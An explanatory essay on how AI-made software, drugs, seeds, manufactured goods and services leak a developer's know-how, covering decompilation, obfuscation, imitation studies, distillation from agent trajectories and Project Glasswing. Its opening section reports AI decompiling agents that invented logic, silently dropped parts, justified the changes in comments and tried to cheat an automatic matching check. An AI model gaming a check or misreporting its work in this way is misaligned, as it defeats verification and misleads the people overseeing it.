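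In 2026, AI agents did much of this work in months. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a three-month attempt to rebuild a commercial first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009). In the first month, three agents decompiled the game and a fourth reviewed their work. They got through about 80% of it, and the game started up, showed its menu and loaded maps.

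The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the logic and left out parts they considered unnecessary. The reviewing agent missed many of these changes because it accepted the justifications in the other agents' comments. Heumann's team then added an automatic check that compared each rebuilt function with the original and returned a pass or a fail. The agents tried to cheat the check at first, but by October, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or $200,000 to $250,000 without them.

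Automatic checking explains much of AI's success at this kind of work. In matching decompilation, which has the strictest check, an agent writes source code, compiles it with the original compiler and settings, and tries again if the result differs from the original file by even one byte. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* points out that agents can repeat this loop for hours without a person grading the work. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis reports leaving an agent running unattended for more than eight hours at a time and making more progress on a snowboarding game in three weeks than in the previous three months.

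Some headlines gave AI too much credit. TechSpot notes that many of the year's finished decompilations built on five or six years of work by volunteers, whose tools had also improved. But agents can also help with new projects. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes how a hobbyist and two helpers used Claude Code to decompile 51% of the code of a 2001 Game Boy Advance game.

On 15 October decomp.dev announced it was closing because "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". Its administrator complained that people were taking volunteers' unfinished projects and racing to release half-working versions with AI. The site shut its public index but will keep its records of existing projects, according to Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities*.

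### How well compiled code keeps a secret

A rival with a compiled program can run it. With the source code, the rival can also change it, but may still not understand the method. Lewis found that code that perfectly matched the original was often so ugly that it helped a reader little more than the machine code.

Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) tested understanding more directly in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. They wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines, so that no AI model could have seen them. They compiled these into 262 versions, many with protections against analysis. For each version, an agent had six tasks that required it to work out what the program did. In one group of programs, for example, it had to learn a secret file format well enough to open existing files and write new ones.

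OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.55 out of 6, at $13.50 per version. It refused many tasks for safety reasons, so the score covers only 181 of the 262. In a separate test without safeguards or a spending limit, it completed all six tasks in a single attempt 88% of the time.

The protections lowered weaker models' scores much more than Astra's. The score of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, fell from 4.69 to 2.50, and that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra lost 0.10 points, though it spent 50% more for each point it scored. The programs were far smaller than the largest commercial ones, which can have millions of lines.

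Compiled code protects a method less than it used to, and the remaining protection depends on how good the rival's AI is. A developer that is a year ahead might ship a program that no rival can analyze today. But rivals can keep their copies, and in a year they may have models that can analyze them. The developer can't add protection to copies it has already released.

Unlike the hobbyists, rivals can also have trouble telling which of their answers are right. For 69 of the 262 versions, some of Astra's attempts without safeguards succeeded and others failed, and Spence and colleagues could tell which only because they had a private answer key. A rival trying to extract a secret method might have several plausible accounts of it and no quick way to choose between them. If the rival can run the program, though, it can partly check those accounts by comparing outputs.

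Easier decompilation also helps users. If a software provider goes out of business, a hospital could have an AI recover enough of the abandoned program to repair it. A developer that makes its compiled programs harder to analyze takes that option away. One protection that Spence and colleagues built fetches a new key from a licensing server each time the program runs, so the program stops working if the server shuts down.

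### Hiding a method inside a copy

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is much harder to understand. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) gives an example close to the leading developer's problem. Alice discovers a faster way to factor large numbers. She wants to sell Bob a program that uses it to break a certain kind of encryption, without revealing the method to him.

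Ideally, Alice's program would be a "virtual black box", meaning that Bob couldn't feasibly learn anything from his copy that he couldn't learn by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs. He could run the copy for as long as he liked and learn no more than he would from hosted software.

Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. A simplified version of their argument uses two programs and two long, secret random numbers, *a* and *b*. The first program returns *b* if its input is *a*, and 0 otherwise. The second program takes another program as its input, runs it on *a*, and returns 1 if the result is *b*, and 0 otherwise.

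If both programs are hosted, an outsider has almost no chance of guessing *a*, so every reply is 0, and the first program looks the same as one that always returns 0. But someone with copies can tell the difference by feeding the first program to the second, which returns 1. Obfuscating the copies doesn't prevent this, because an obfuscated first program still returns *b* when it runs on *a*.

The full proof combines these ideas in a single program. An attacker who has any program that does the same thing can recover the original's entire source code. Like most of cryptography, the proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It rules out a general tool that could protect any program so that a copy reveals no more than a hosted version would. Barak and colleagues admit that their example is "somewhat contrived", and the proof leaves open whether Alice could hide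 her particular method.

They also proposed a weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same output for the same input, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Given such a number, one program searches for the two primes and answers "true" if it finds them. The other answers "true" without checking. If the conjecture is correct, the two programs must be indistinguishable after obfuscation.

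Researchers later showed that, for efficient obfuscators, this guarantee is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation, as *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts. The obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of similar size that does the same job. The obfuscated version of Alice's program therefore hides her factoring method if some version of similar size can. Alice may not know whether such a version exists, and if none does, the obfuscated program reveals her method.

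Cryptographers had no plausible way to build such an obfuscator until 2013, and the early designs were very inefficient. The one implementation that Barak knew of turned a circuit of 16 logic gates into a 31-gigabyte file. Even after improvements, the output of one family of designs grew with the fifth power of the input formula's size, so a formula ten times as large could produce an output 100,000 times as large.

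Newer designs are more efficient. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removed one major bottleneck, though a decryption step still takes up most of the computation. The Ethereum Foundation's research group PSE is trying to build a usable version. Its 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*, aimed to obfuscate programs with inputs of at least 64 bits, about eight letters of text, and was 10% complete early in the year. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, which introduces an interview with the team, describes truly practical obfuscation as still a long way off. A developer that wants to ship a drug-design program today has to use ordinary protections like those that Astra got through.

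### A repair that points to the flaw

A security patch is especially hard to share without revealing the knowledge behind it. Suppose the leading developer's AI finds a serious flaw in software that runs on a billion phones. Users need a repaired version but no explanation. However, the repaired version differs from the old one where the flaw was, so an attacker may be able to find the flaw by comparing them. People who have not installed the repair may then be in more danger than before.

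Shipping only compiled code does not stop attackers from exploiting flaws. Spence and colleagues cite a US government catalogue of exploited flaws, 46.5% of which come from vendors that do not release their source code. AI can also help attackers exploit a flaw faster once they learn of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which models tried to turn flaws from the previous three months into working attacks. Astra, without its usual safeguards, succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Users may therefore have less time to install a fix before they are attacked.

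Barak lists patches among the possible uses of virtual black box obfuscation, which would let a company publish a repair without revealing the flaw. Indistinguishability obfuscation does not directly offer this protection, because its guarantee covers only programs that behave identically, and a patched program must behave differently from the original on at least one input.

Hosted software largely avoids the problem. The provider repairs its own machines, which protects every user at once, and outsiders never receive the old and new versions to compare. Phones, cars and medical pumps need their own copies, so their makers have to distribute the repair. Withholding it would leave everyone exposed to whoever finds the flaw next, possibly with a similar AI. The developer can at least delay publishing a detailed explanation until most users have updated, which gives users some extra time, though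 not much against a capable attacker.

In this case, the patch mainly reveals a way to attack old phones. Like the pill, a patch reveals very little about the AI used to make it.

### One solution or a general AI

Many programs that an AI writes can be shared without passing on the skill that produced them. Suppose the leading developer's AI writes a program that calculates the right dose of a drug from a patient's weight and kidney function. A rival that decompiled it perfectly would learn how to calculate doses of that drug, but would not gain the AI's skill at writing such programs.

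Anyone who copies a program that contains the AI itself also gets the AI's abilities, which lie in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A rival doesn't have to decompile or understand these numbers to run the model on its own problems, train it further and use it to develop the next one. If the rival has enough computers, a stolen or purchased copy could cut the time it needs to match the developer's current AI from eighteen months to a few days.

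Restricting what users can ask a program gives little protection once they have a copy of it. A design program might accept only descriptions of diseases, but if it runs on a general AI, a skilled rival could remove the input form and use the AI for other things. A program can also contain a valuable method without containing an AI, as Alice's does. If a delivery-planning program used a new algorithm that could also make AI training cheaper, selling copies would risk more of the developer's lead than one would expect from a program with such a modest purpose.

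A developer could reduce the risk by having its AI write a smaller program for each task and shipping only that. The hospital would then get a program for one disease, or one family of diseases, and have to return to the developer for others. The programs most useful for unforeseen problems usually contain the most general ability, so they are also the most dangerous to hand to a rival. A developer protecting its lead would have to host those programs itself or withhold them.

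### Stallman's objection to hosted software

In *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, Richard Stallman argues that people should refuse hosted software when a program on their own computer could do the same job. He founded the free software movement, which holds that users should be able to run, study, change and share the programs they use.

Stallman asks readers to imagine that they had all the programs, data and computing power they needed. If they could then do a task without communicating with anyone else's computers, the task is their own computing and they deserve to control it. Translating a letter passes this test, but buying something from a shop does not, because the shop has to take part. Designing a molecule for one's own patient passes too, so a hospital that used a hosted design program would give up control it deserves. He says this holds even if the hospital can't obtain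 the program or a powerful enough computer.

In Stallman's view, a host has more power over users than a company that sells compiled programs. Users of a compiled program have a file they can study, though doing so is laborious. A host can change the program without telling anyone, receives all the data that users send, and can raise prices once they depend on it. Publishing the server's source code would let skilled users set up their own servers, but it would not give them control of the original. Stallman also puts little trust in contracts, since customers may be unable to detect a breach or afford to sue.

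A provider can reply that some of this control protects the public. OpenAI has Astra refuse to write working attacks on software, monitors the model for unauthorized actions, and can tighten or relax these safeguards after release, which nobody can do with a copy on someone else's computer. OpenAI also offers not to retain some business customers' data.

The reply has some force, but part of Stallman's complaint still stands. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Users cannot switch off a check that stops their task. A promise not to retain data also gives customers little assurance because, as Stallman warns, they may have no way of knowing whether the provider has kept that promise.

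The case for hosting is strongest for a general AI, because users could do dangerous things with it and rivals could use it to catch up. The case is much weaker for the dosing program, which could do little harm if a rival obtained it and would barely reduce the developer's lead. A developer that hosts it anyway most likely wants to keep charging for it. Hospitals could reasonably insist on a copy, preferably with the source code, so they can check how the program calculates a dose and correct it if the developer no longer will.

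## Physical goods

Physical goods seem to separate a benefit from the knowledge behind it more cleanly than software does, but a buyer can send the object to a laboratory for analysis. How much a rival gains from this depends greatly on the kind of object.

### What a laboratory can learn from an object

The object's composition (the substances it contains and their proportions) is usually the easiest thing to recover. The design is harder, because the laboratory has to work out how the parts fit together and which features matter. The process is usually the hardest. It includes every step, temperature, tool and test used to turn the raw materials into the object.

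A metallurgist can measure how much nickel and cobalt a jet engine's turbine blade contains, scan its cooling channels, and see that the whole blade is a single crystal, but she still won't know how fast to cool the mould. Several cooling schedules might occasionally produce a good blade, and the finished blade holds few traces of the one the factory used. It holds no trace of the schedules that failed, and finding those may have cost the manufacturer more than anything else.

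A copier also has to make the object reliably. If only one blade in fifty comes out sound, the copier has the design but can't supply an airline. Raising that share often takes tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A buyer can't extract this skill from a blade, and might not find it in the manufacturer's files either.

### A pill and an antibody

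Most pills contain a small molecule. Aspirin, for example, has 21 atoms. A chemist can weigh such a molecule precisely enough to work out which atoms it contains, then use magnetic resonance to find out how they connect. She can then look for her own way to make it. Her method doesn't have to match the original, because the molecule works the same way whichever method she uses. The economist Edwin Mansfield wrote in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that without patents, an imitator could often determine a new drug's composition and start producing it fairly quickly and cheaply.

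Antibody drugs are much harder to copy. An antibody is a protein of roughly 20,000 atoms that manufacturers produce in living cells. A laboratory can read the order of its building blocks from a sample. But the cells also attach sugar chains to the protein, and these differ from one molecule to the next. The mixture of sugar chains can change how the drug behaves in the body, and it depends on the cell line, what the manufacturer feeds the cells and the conditions in the tank.

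A rival without the original cells has to develop its own cell line and adjust the process until its mixture is close enough to the original. It may then have to run trials to show that the remaining differences don't matter. Regulators call an approved copy a "biosimilar" because it must be highly similar to the original but need not be identical. The original manufacturer faces a milder version of the same problem whenever it changes its process.

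Antibodies are harder to copy than pills, but that is a poor reason for a developer to choose them as a treatment. They usually cost more to make, need refrigeration and have to be injected or infused. Because they are hard to copy, it is also harder for anyone else to supply patients if the manufacturer stops. Similarly, a country that receives vaccine doses does not learn from them how to make the vaccine.

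### How long companies keep their products to themselves

A 1981 study by Mansfield and his co-workers was the first attempt to measure the cost of imitation. They collected figures for 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating company estimated how much an imitation would cost and how long it would take. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long.

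Suppose a rival working alone would have needed five years, as the innovator did. At the average ratio it would have needed three and a half, so the leakage would have been a year and a half. In the earlier example, buying the pill cut a rival's work from five years to one. That is much more leakage than was typical in this sample, though a small-molecule drug without a patent might come close to it.

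Imitation costs varied widely around the averages. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to develop. In many of these cases, the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products, and rivals couldn't get it from the innovator's patents.

These ratios don't isolate what a rival learned from the object. Imitators could also read publications or hire the innovator's staff, so the object's contribution was probably smaller than the total saving. But Mansfield's costs include building a factory and launching the product, which a rival would have to pay for even with the complete recipe, so a high ratio may reflect only the expense of the factory.

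Patents also raised the ratios, because the figures include the cost of inventing around patents. Companies estimated that a patent raised imitation costs by a median of about 30% for prescription drugs, but only about 7% in electronics and machinery. A rival in a country that ignored foreign patents would avoid this cost. Even with patents in force, competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

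In 1985 Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to study how quickly information reaches competitors. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and generally had detailed information about the product or process itself within about a year. Many products take longer than 18 months to develop, so rivals often hear of one before it exists to be taken apart. That information has to come from people, such as suppliers, former employees or colleagues at a conference, and it can leak this way even if a developer ships only finished goods. Together, the two studies suggest that rivals can't make a product until well after they find out how it works.

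Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business about how companies learn of each other's technology. The managers rated each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Taking the product apart scored 4.83 for learning about new products and 4.07 for new processes. Hiring the innovator's researchers scored 4.08 and 4.02. Independent research scored highest for both, at 5.00 and 4.76. One manager explained that finding out what a competitor has done can also help a company's own research. A rival with a capable AI could do much more independent research than the companies in this survey, whatever the leading developer withheld.

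### Secrecy for products and for processes

Levin and colleagues also asked how well different methods protect an innovation. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, asked American research laboratories similar questions in 1994 and received 1,478 responses. They asked respondents to estimate the percentage of innovations that each method had effectively protected over three years, rather than rate the methods on a seven-point scale.

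| Survey | Secrecy, products | Secrecy, processes | Patents, products | Patents, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983, all industries (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.57 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 3.52 |
| 1994, all industries | 51.0% | 50.6% | 34.8% | 23.3% |
| 1994, drugs | 53.6% | 68.1% | 50.2% | 36.2% |
| 1994, semiconductors | 60.0% | 57.5% | 26.7% | 23.3% |

The 1983 answers fit the turbine blade. Secrecy worked better for processes, which stay inside the factory, than for products, which companies advertise and want customers to handle. Patents worked better for products than for processes. A company can usually tell when a competitor sells a copy of its product, but it can't easily see what happens inside the competitor's plant.

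In the 1994 survey, secrecy no longer protected processes better than products. It protected half of all new products, which is surprising if anyone can buy a product and examine it. Timing may explain part of this. Cohen and colleagues note that companies may hide a product until its launch and then depend on patents, marketing or a head start. A manager could truthfully count that as effective secrecy, but it would end with the first sale and offer little protection to a developer that planned to ship the product around the world. Among drug laboratories, whose products chemists can often analyze easily, secrecy still protected processes considerably better than products.

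Companies had also come to depend on secrecy much more. Cohen and colleagues compared the surveys across 33 industries, using only large firms from their own sample to match the earlier one. The number of industries in which secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products rose from none in 1983 to 24 in 1994. For processes, it rose from 12 to 31. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know the cause. The surveys used different scales, so the results can't be compared exactly, but the researchers doubt that the wording explains the change, partly because Japanese companies that answered the same questions at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods. One American equipment manufacturer said an advantage of secrecy is that "it is cheap."

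Companies can combine secrecy with patents. Cohen and colleagues cite chemical firms that patent some elements of an innovation and keep others secret. A developer could likewise patent a medicine's molecule, which a competent chemist would identify anyway, and keep the manufacturing method secret.

In both surveys, managers rated being first to market above secrecy for new products, though only slightly in 1994. A company with a head start can improve its product and win customers while competitors are still copying the first version. A head start should help the leading developer even more than an ordinary manufacturer, because its AI could design several better drugs in the time a rival takes to copy one.

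Later research makes Mansfield's figure of about a year look too pessimistic for some purposes. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to track the spread of ideas. The most common delay before one firm's science appeared in another firm's work averaged 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology among the same companies. Competitors may still learn of an idea within a year, because citations appear only after someone has absorbed the idea, done further work and published the results. The difference between the two delays gives a rough idea of how much time a company gains by not publishing, although science and technology differ in other ways that could affect the speed.

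All of this evidence comes from a time when people did the copying. AI agents can rebuild programs quickly partly because a computer checks each attempt against the original. Similarly, a chemist copying a small-molecule drug can compare her sample with the purchased pill on the same instruments. Checking a copied antibody or turbine blade takes longer, because someone has to grow the cells or cast the metal and then test properties that no single instrument measures. AI will probably speed up copying pills more than copying things whose quality depends on a long physical process.

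### When a rival only has to use the product

A rival can gain from some goods without copying them. Computer chips are the most important example for a developer guarding a lead in AI. An engineer can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph its circuits, but she can't learn from the photographs how to run a factory that prints billions of them with almost no faults. By the standards of the surveys, the main secret behind the chip is well protected.

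Supplying finished chips rather than their designs does little to protect an AI developer's lead, because a rival can use the chips without knowing how they are made. If a rival is eighteen months behind and would spend twelve of those months waiting for computers to finish training, new chips that run twice as fast would save it six months, even if nobody at the company opened one. A finished cure, by contrast, would hardly help a rival catch up.

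The same applies to robots that assemble data centres, equipment for making chips, and cheap power plants in a country where electricity limits AI development. Each is a finished outcome in the ordinary sense, and each could help a rival catch up. A developer that followed the policy strictly would have to consider what a laboratory could learn from each product and what a competing AI company could do with it. Medicines, blankets and water filters pass easily, but many of the goods that would most help a poor country's economy are less clear, because general-purpose machinery and energy help every industry, including AI.

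### Seeds and other goods that make more of themselves

A farmer who buys seed also buys the means of producing more. If each seed yields fifty that are fit to plant, one bag could become 125,000 bags after three harvests. The farmer can do this without understanding the plant's genes. The process for making a product is usually the hardest thing to recover, but a rival breeder who has the seed doesn't need to work it out, because the plant performs it.

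Breeders have found ways to limit seed saving. Hybrid maize comes from crossing two parent lines, which the breeder keeps. Its seed grows into a vigorous crop, but the next generation is uneven and yields less, so farmers buy new seed each year. Soybeans grown from saved seed keep their parents' traits, so sellers have relied on the law. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against an Indiana farmer who had bought soybeans cheaply from a grain elevator, then grown and saved those with Monsanto's patented resistance to a weedkiller. The court held that buying a patented seed does not give a farmer the right to make copies of it.

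Hybrid seed still works if the relationship with the seller turns hostile, but it gives only one good harvest. A patent works only where courts will enforce it. Recipients can keep growing a seed that breeds true after the supplier has gone, which is a great advantage over a pill. If the leading developer's AI designed a wheat that survived drought, releasing it as seed that breeds true would give away the item, its design and the means of production, but would reveal hardly anything about the AI. A developer concerned only with its lead in AI could accept the commercial loss.

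Machines that could reproduce would be another matter, since a general-purpose machine could make many things besides copies of itself.

### Drexler's limited assemblers

The engineer K. Eric Drexler considered how to share molecular assemblers in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book that did much to popularize the idea of nanotechnology. These tiny, hypothetical machines would build objects by putting molecules in place one after another. An unrestricted assembler could make almost anything that physics allows, including more assemblers and new weapons, so whoever had one would have the technology's whole power.

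Drexler suggested giving people limited assemblers, which could build useful products but not copy themselves or make dangerous things. For researchers who needed more freedom, he proposed sealed laboratories, small closed devices containing unrestricted assemblers. A user could direct experiments from outside and receive the results as information, but no assembler could leave, and an attempt to break in would destroy the contents.

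A limited assembler resembles outcomes-only delivery, because its owner gets products without the general ability to make whatever she likes. A sealed laboratory, however, would teach its users a great deal about nanotechnology. Drexler accepted this because he was trying to stop the spread of dangerous objects, not of the science. A developer protecting its lead would see the laboratory as a serious leak, because a rival could use it to learn the technology even without being able to remove the assembler.

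Drexler later dropped the tiny self-copying machines that the original picture depended on. Drexler (2006) calls them needlessly complex and inefficient in a letter that opens *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the twentieth-anniversary edition of the book. He came to favour a nanofactory, a desktop device in which fixed molecular machines pass parts along and join them into larger ones. He and Chris Phoenix argued for this approach in a 2004 paper, "Safe exponential manufacturing". According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a machine pulled out of such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket.

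This removes one reason for limited assemblers. If nobody needs to build a self-copying machine to get the products, governments can ban such machines outright with little loss, as Phoenix and Drexler say they should. The problem of general power remains, but it moves from the assembler to the factory. Drexler's letter describes a ten-kilogram nanofactory that could turn simple chemicals into ten kilograms of computers, medical devices or solar material in hours or less. If it could also build another nanofactory, and each took twelve hours to build, one factory could become about a million in ten days. Although every part would be inert when removed from the factory, the owner would still have nearly everything the assembler had offered.

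Phoenix and Drexler expect weapons to be easier to build than self-copying machines and more likely to attract investment, and they treat the danger as a matter for arms control. Their later view therefore supports supplying the products of nanotechnology more than supplying the factories. A developer that did supply factories would need to block them from building certain designs, which would make them larger versions of the limited assembler.

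*Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology*, from Phoenix's own organization, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argues that regulators should control the ability to manufacture separately from the resulting products, instead of choosing a single level of restriction for the whole technology. It also warns that too much restriction would give people a stronger incentive to develop nanotechnology in secret. Under outcomes-only delivery, a country that received goods but no factories could likewise decide to build its own in secret.

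Advanced manufacturing could also make products easier to copy. In a fictional scene in Foresight Institute's *Working with Nanotechnology*, a customer sends a manufacturer a bag of sweet-smelling brown resin and asks for furniture with the same scent. A laboratory takes the sample apart and returns software with the molecular description and building instructions. The process is no secret in that world, because any factory can make whatever a laboratory has described. Nobody has built a nanofactory, and the scene is only an illustration. But it shows that manufactured goods are protected from copying today because manufacturing is difficult, and a very capable AI might make it easier.

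### From AlphaFold to a private drug engine

Drug discovery is a more immediate case. Closely related organizations there have tried several forms of delivery in turn. In 2021 DeepMind published a detailed paper on AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein shapes, along with the code, so other scientists could study the method and run or adapt the program.

AlphaFold 3, which followed in May 2024, could also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including potential drugs. This made it more valuable to drug companies. DeepMind described the method in a journal but at first withheld the code. Researchers could use a website that limited how many predictions they ran and which molecules they tried. After many of them protested, DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use.

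Other groups had already begun building their own versions from the published description, and Scientific American reports that some have come close to matching AlphaFold 3. Boltz-2, one of the open models, was released in 2025 by scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It also predicts how tightly a drug will bind to its target, which had usually required slow physics-based calculations. Because DeepMind had published how its model worked, withholding the code delayed other groups only for a limited time.

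Isomorphic Labs withheld both when it announced IsoDDE in February 2026. The company says IsoDDE beats Boltz-2 and the physics-based methods at predicting how tightly drugs bind. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who works on open versions of AlphaFold, was especially impressed by its results on molecules unlike those in its training data. He inferred that the company had done "something pretty novel", but couldn't tell what.

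Competitors immediately began guessing how Isomorphic had made the advance. Its president, Max Jaderberg, would say only that it combined computing power, data and algorithms. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to obtain drug firms' private data, so outsiders couldn't know how much that data had helped. Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential, because his own team was still making gains with public data. He described the result as a new baseline to match and also to surpass.

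Isomorphic plans to make its money from medicines. It has deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds. It is also developing its own drugs, which had not reached clinical trials as of February. When one of these drugs goes on sale, chemists will be able to analyze it and may learn which part of a protein it binds to. That could help them design a competing drug, but it would do little to help them rebuild IsoDDE. Public databases already hold more than 200,000 measured protein structures, so a dozen new drugs would add almost nothing to the data available for training a rival model. Judging by the surveys of older industries, leaks are more likely to come from Isomorphic's staff and partners.

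Anthropic has moved in the same direction while continuing to sell access to its Claude models. It has a drug programme, and Reuters' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reported in September that the company had set up a laboratory for physical biology work. An AI company with its own laboratory can test promising molecules without giving them to someone else, so it can keep the designs secret until it is ready to apply for a patent.

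Anthropic's motives, like Isomorphic's, are largely commercial, and its drug programme does not stop rivals from distilling the models it sells elsewhere. The two companies' choices do show that investors will fund a developer that keeps its best tool and sells what the tool discovers, at least for products as profitable as new medicines. They give no evidence that anyone would fund the same approach for a drought-resistant seed that farmers could save, or for a drug for patients who cannot pay.

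## Services performed directly

A service gives its recipient only the effect of the work. A chemist can analyze a pill, but a passenger who takes a driverless taxi to the station gets no copy of the driving program, and a hundred more rides would not teach her how to write one.

A rival company could learn a little more by riding. It could film how the car merges into traffic, note which sensors are on the roof and count how often the car brakes for no reason. It would know roughly how well the car drives, but still lack the program, the training data and the sensor readings behind each decision. A taxi ride probably reveals less about how it is produced than any pill or program does. Many other services take place on the customer's premises or computers, where the customer can watch the work as well as receive the result.

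### The record an agent leaves behind

An AI agent that repairs a customer's software issues a command, reads what the computer returns and chooses the next command. If it works on the customer's machine, the customer can save every command and response, a record researchers call a trajectory. Customers have good reason to keep this record, in case the agent deletes the wrong file. But a rival that poses as a customer can use it for distillation, which means training its own model to imitate the agent.

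*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) tested how much can be learned from records of a model's work that contain no reasoning. The teacher was GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model whose reasoning is hidden from customers. Luna carried out 90 tasks, three times each, in AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps for a user. The researchers removed everything except the commands from Luna's replies, trained two much smaller open models on the 270 records, and tested them on 168 new tasks. They ran a second experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software, using 2,970 records of Luna's successful repairs to other projects.

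| Model | AppWorld tasks completed | Software problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, the teacher | 89.3% | 88.2% |
| 4-billion-parameter student, untrained | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| The same, trained on commands | 35.1% | 18.0% |
| The same, trained on commands and summaries | 48.2% | 27.8% |
| 32-billion-parameter student, untrained | 11.5% | 5.8% |
| The same, trained on commands | 44.4% | 27.8% |
| The same, trained on commands and summaries | 59.1% | 35.2% |

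On AppWorld, commands alone closed about a third of the gap between the smaller student and Luna. The summaries in the table are short notes that OpenAI returns to customers about Luna's reasoning. OpenAI could stop returning them, but a rival could write substitutes. In a test with an open teacher, Kopiczko and colleagues had the teacher explain each command afterward, without seeing its original reasoning. The smaller student scored 17.9% with commands alone, 29.0% with these explanations and 34.5% with summaries of the teacher's real reasoning.

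Hiding the reasoning still deprives a copier of some useful training data. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 2,322 records of Google's Gemini 3 Pro using websites that included its reasoning. The trained model's score on the WebArena test rose from 31.0% to 41.5%, and the researchers found that the reasoning accounted for part of the gain.

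The skill also carried over to unfamiliar systems. Lù and Reddy's student model improved its score from 33.3% to 51.5% on basic tasks in ServiceNow, business software that was new to it. A rival could therefore collect records on one customer's system and use them to improve an agent for other customers.

This kind of training can be cheap. *SERA* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, describes a coding agent that cost $2,000 to train, including generating its practice records, and scored up to 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Specialising it to one company's code would take about 8,000 records and cost $1,300.

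All these students were small models that started far behind their teachers and stayed behind. A rival eighteen months behind the leading developer would start with a much stronger model that could already do most of the tasks in these tests, so it would have less to learn from them. None of these experiments measured how many months such a rival would save.

A rival can also use a record without training anything, by having its own agent read it. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) gave agents private instructions for 75 specialised tasks, such as analysing DNA sequences. The formulas, thresholds and procedures in these instructions raised the agents' success rate from 45.2% to 58.1%. Agents that wrote their own instructions from the records alone reached 53.9%. Measured by partial progress on the tasks, three ways of reusing the records gave agents between 44.7% and 67.1% of the benefit of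 the private instructions.

Xu and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the records, replacing the secret formulas and thresholds with general descriptions. The rewritten records kept the final results and the order of the steps, so an auditor could still follow the work, but they no longer helped the copying agents. The researchers also watermarked the records with harmless habits, which later identified a model trained on those records at least 93.6% of the time. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (Meng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method. Rewriting and watermarking both assume that the developer controls the record, but a customer whose own computer logged the commands has the unedited version.

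The developer could instead do the work on its own machines. A customer would send in a faulty program, for example, and get a repaired one back. This hides the agent's steps from rivals, but also from customers who want to check them. It cannot be used for some jobs, such as repairing a system that has to keep running.

### Watching the work and examining the result

People can also learn from a service. If the developer's robots operate on patients in an ordinary hospital, the nurses see which instruments the robot uses and what it does when a patient bleeds. A surgeon who watches fifty operations may be able to perform a simpler version. The developer could run its own clinics, but then its employees would know the procedure, and rivals could hire them. Replacing the employees with machines would prevent this, but it would also remove the people most likely to report problems.

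The effect of a service can also reveal information about how it was performed. A patient injected in a closed clinic leaves with the drug in her blood, and a laboratory may be able to identify it from a sample. A scan may show where a surgeon cut. A taxi ride leaks little information partly because a passenger's arrival at the station shows little about how she got there.

### Project Glasswing

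In April 2026, Anthropic said it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public because attackers could use it too. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations so they could repair important software first.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: seven large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Nvidia and Broadcom), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. According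 to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

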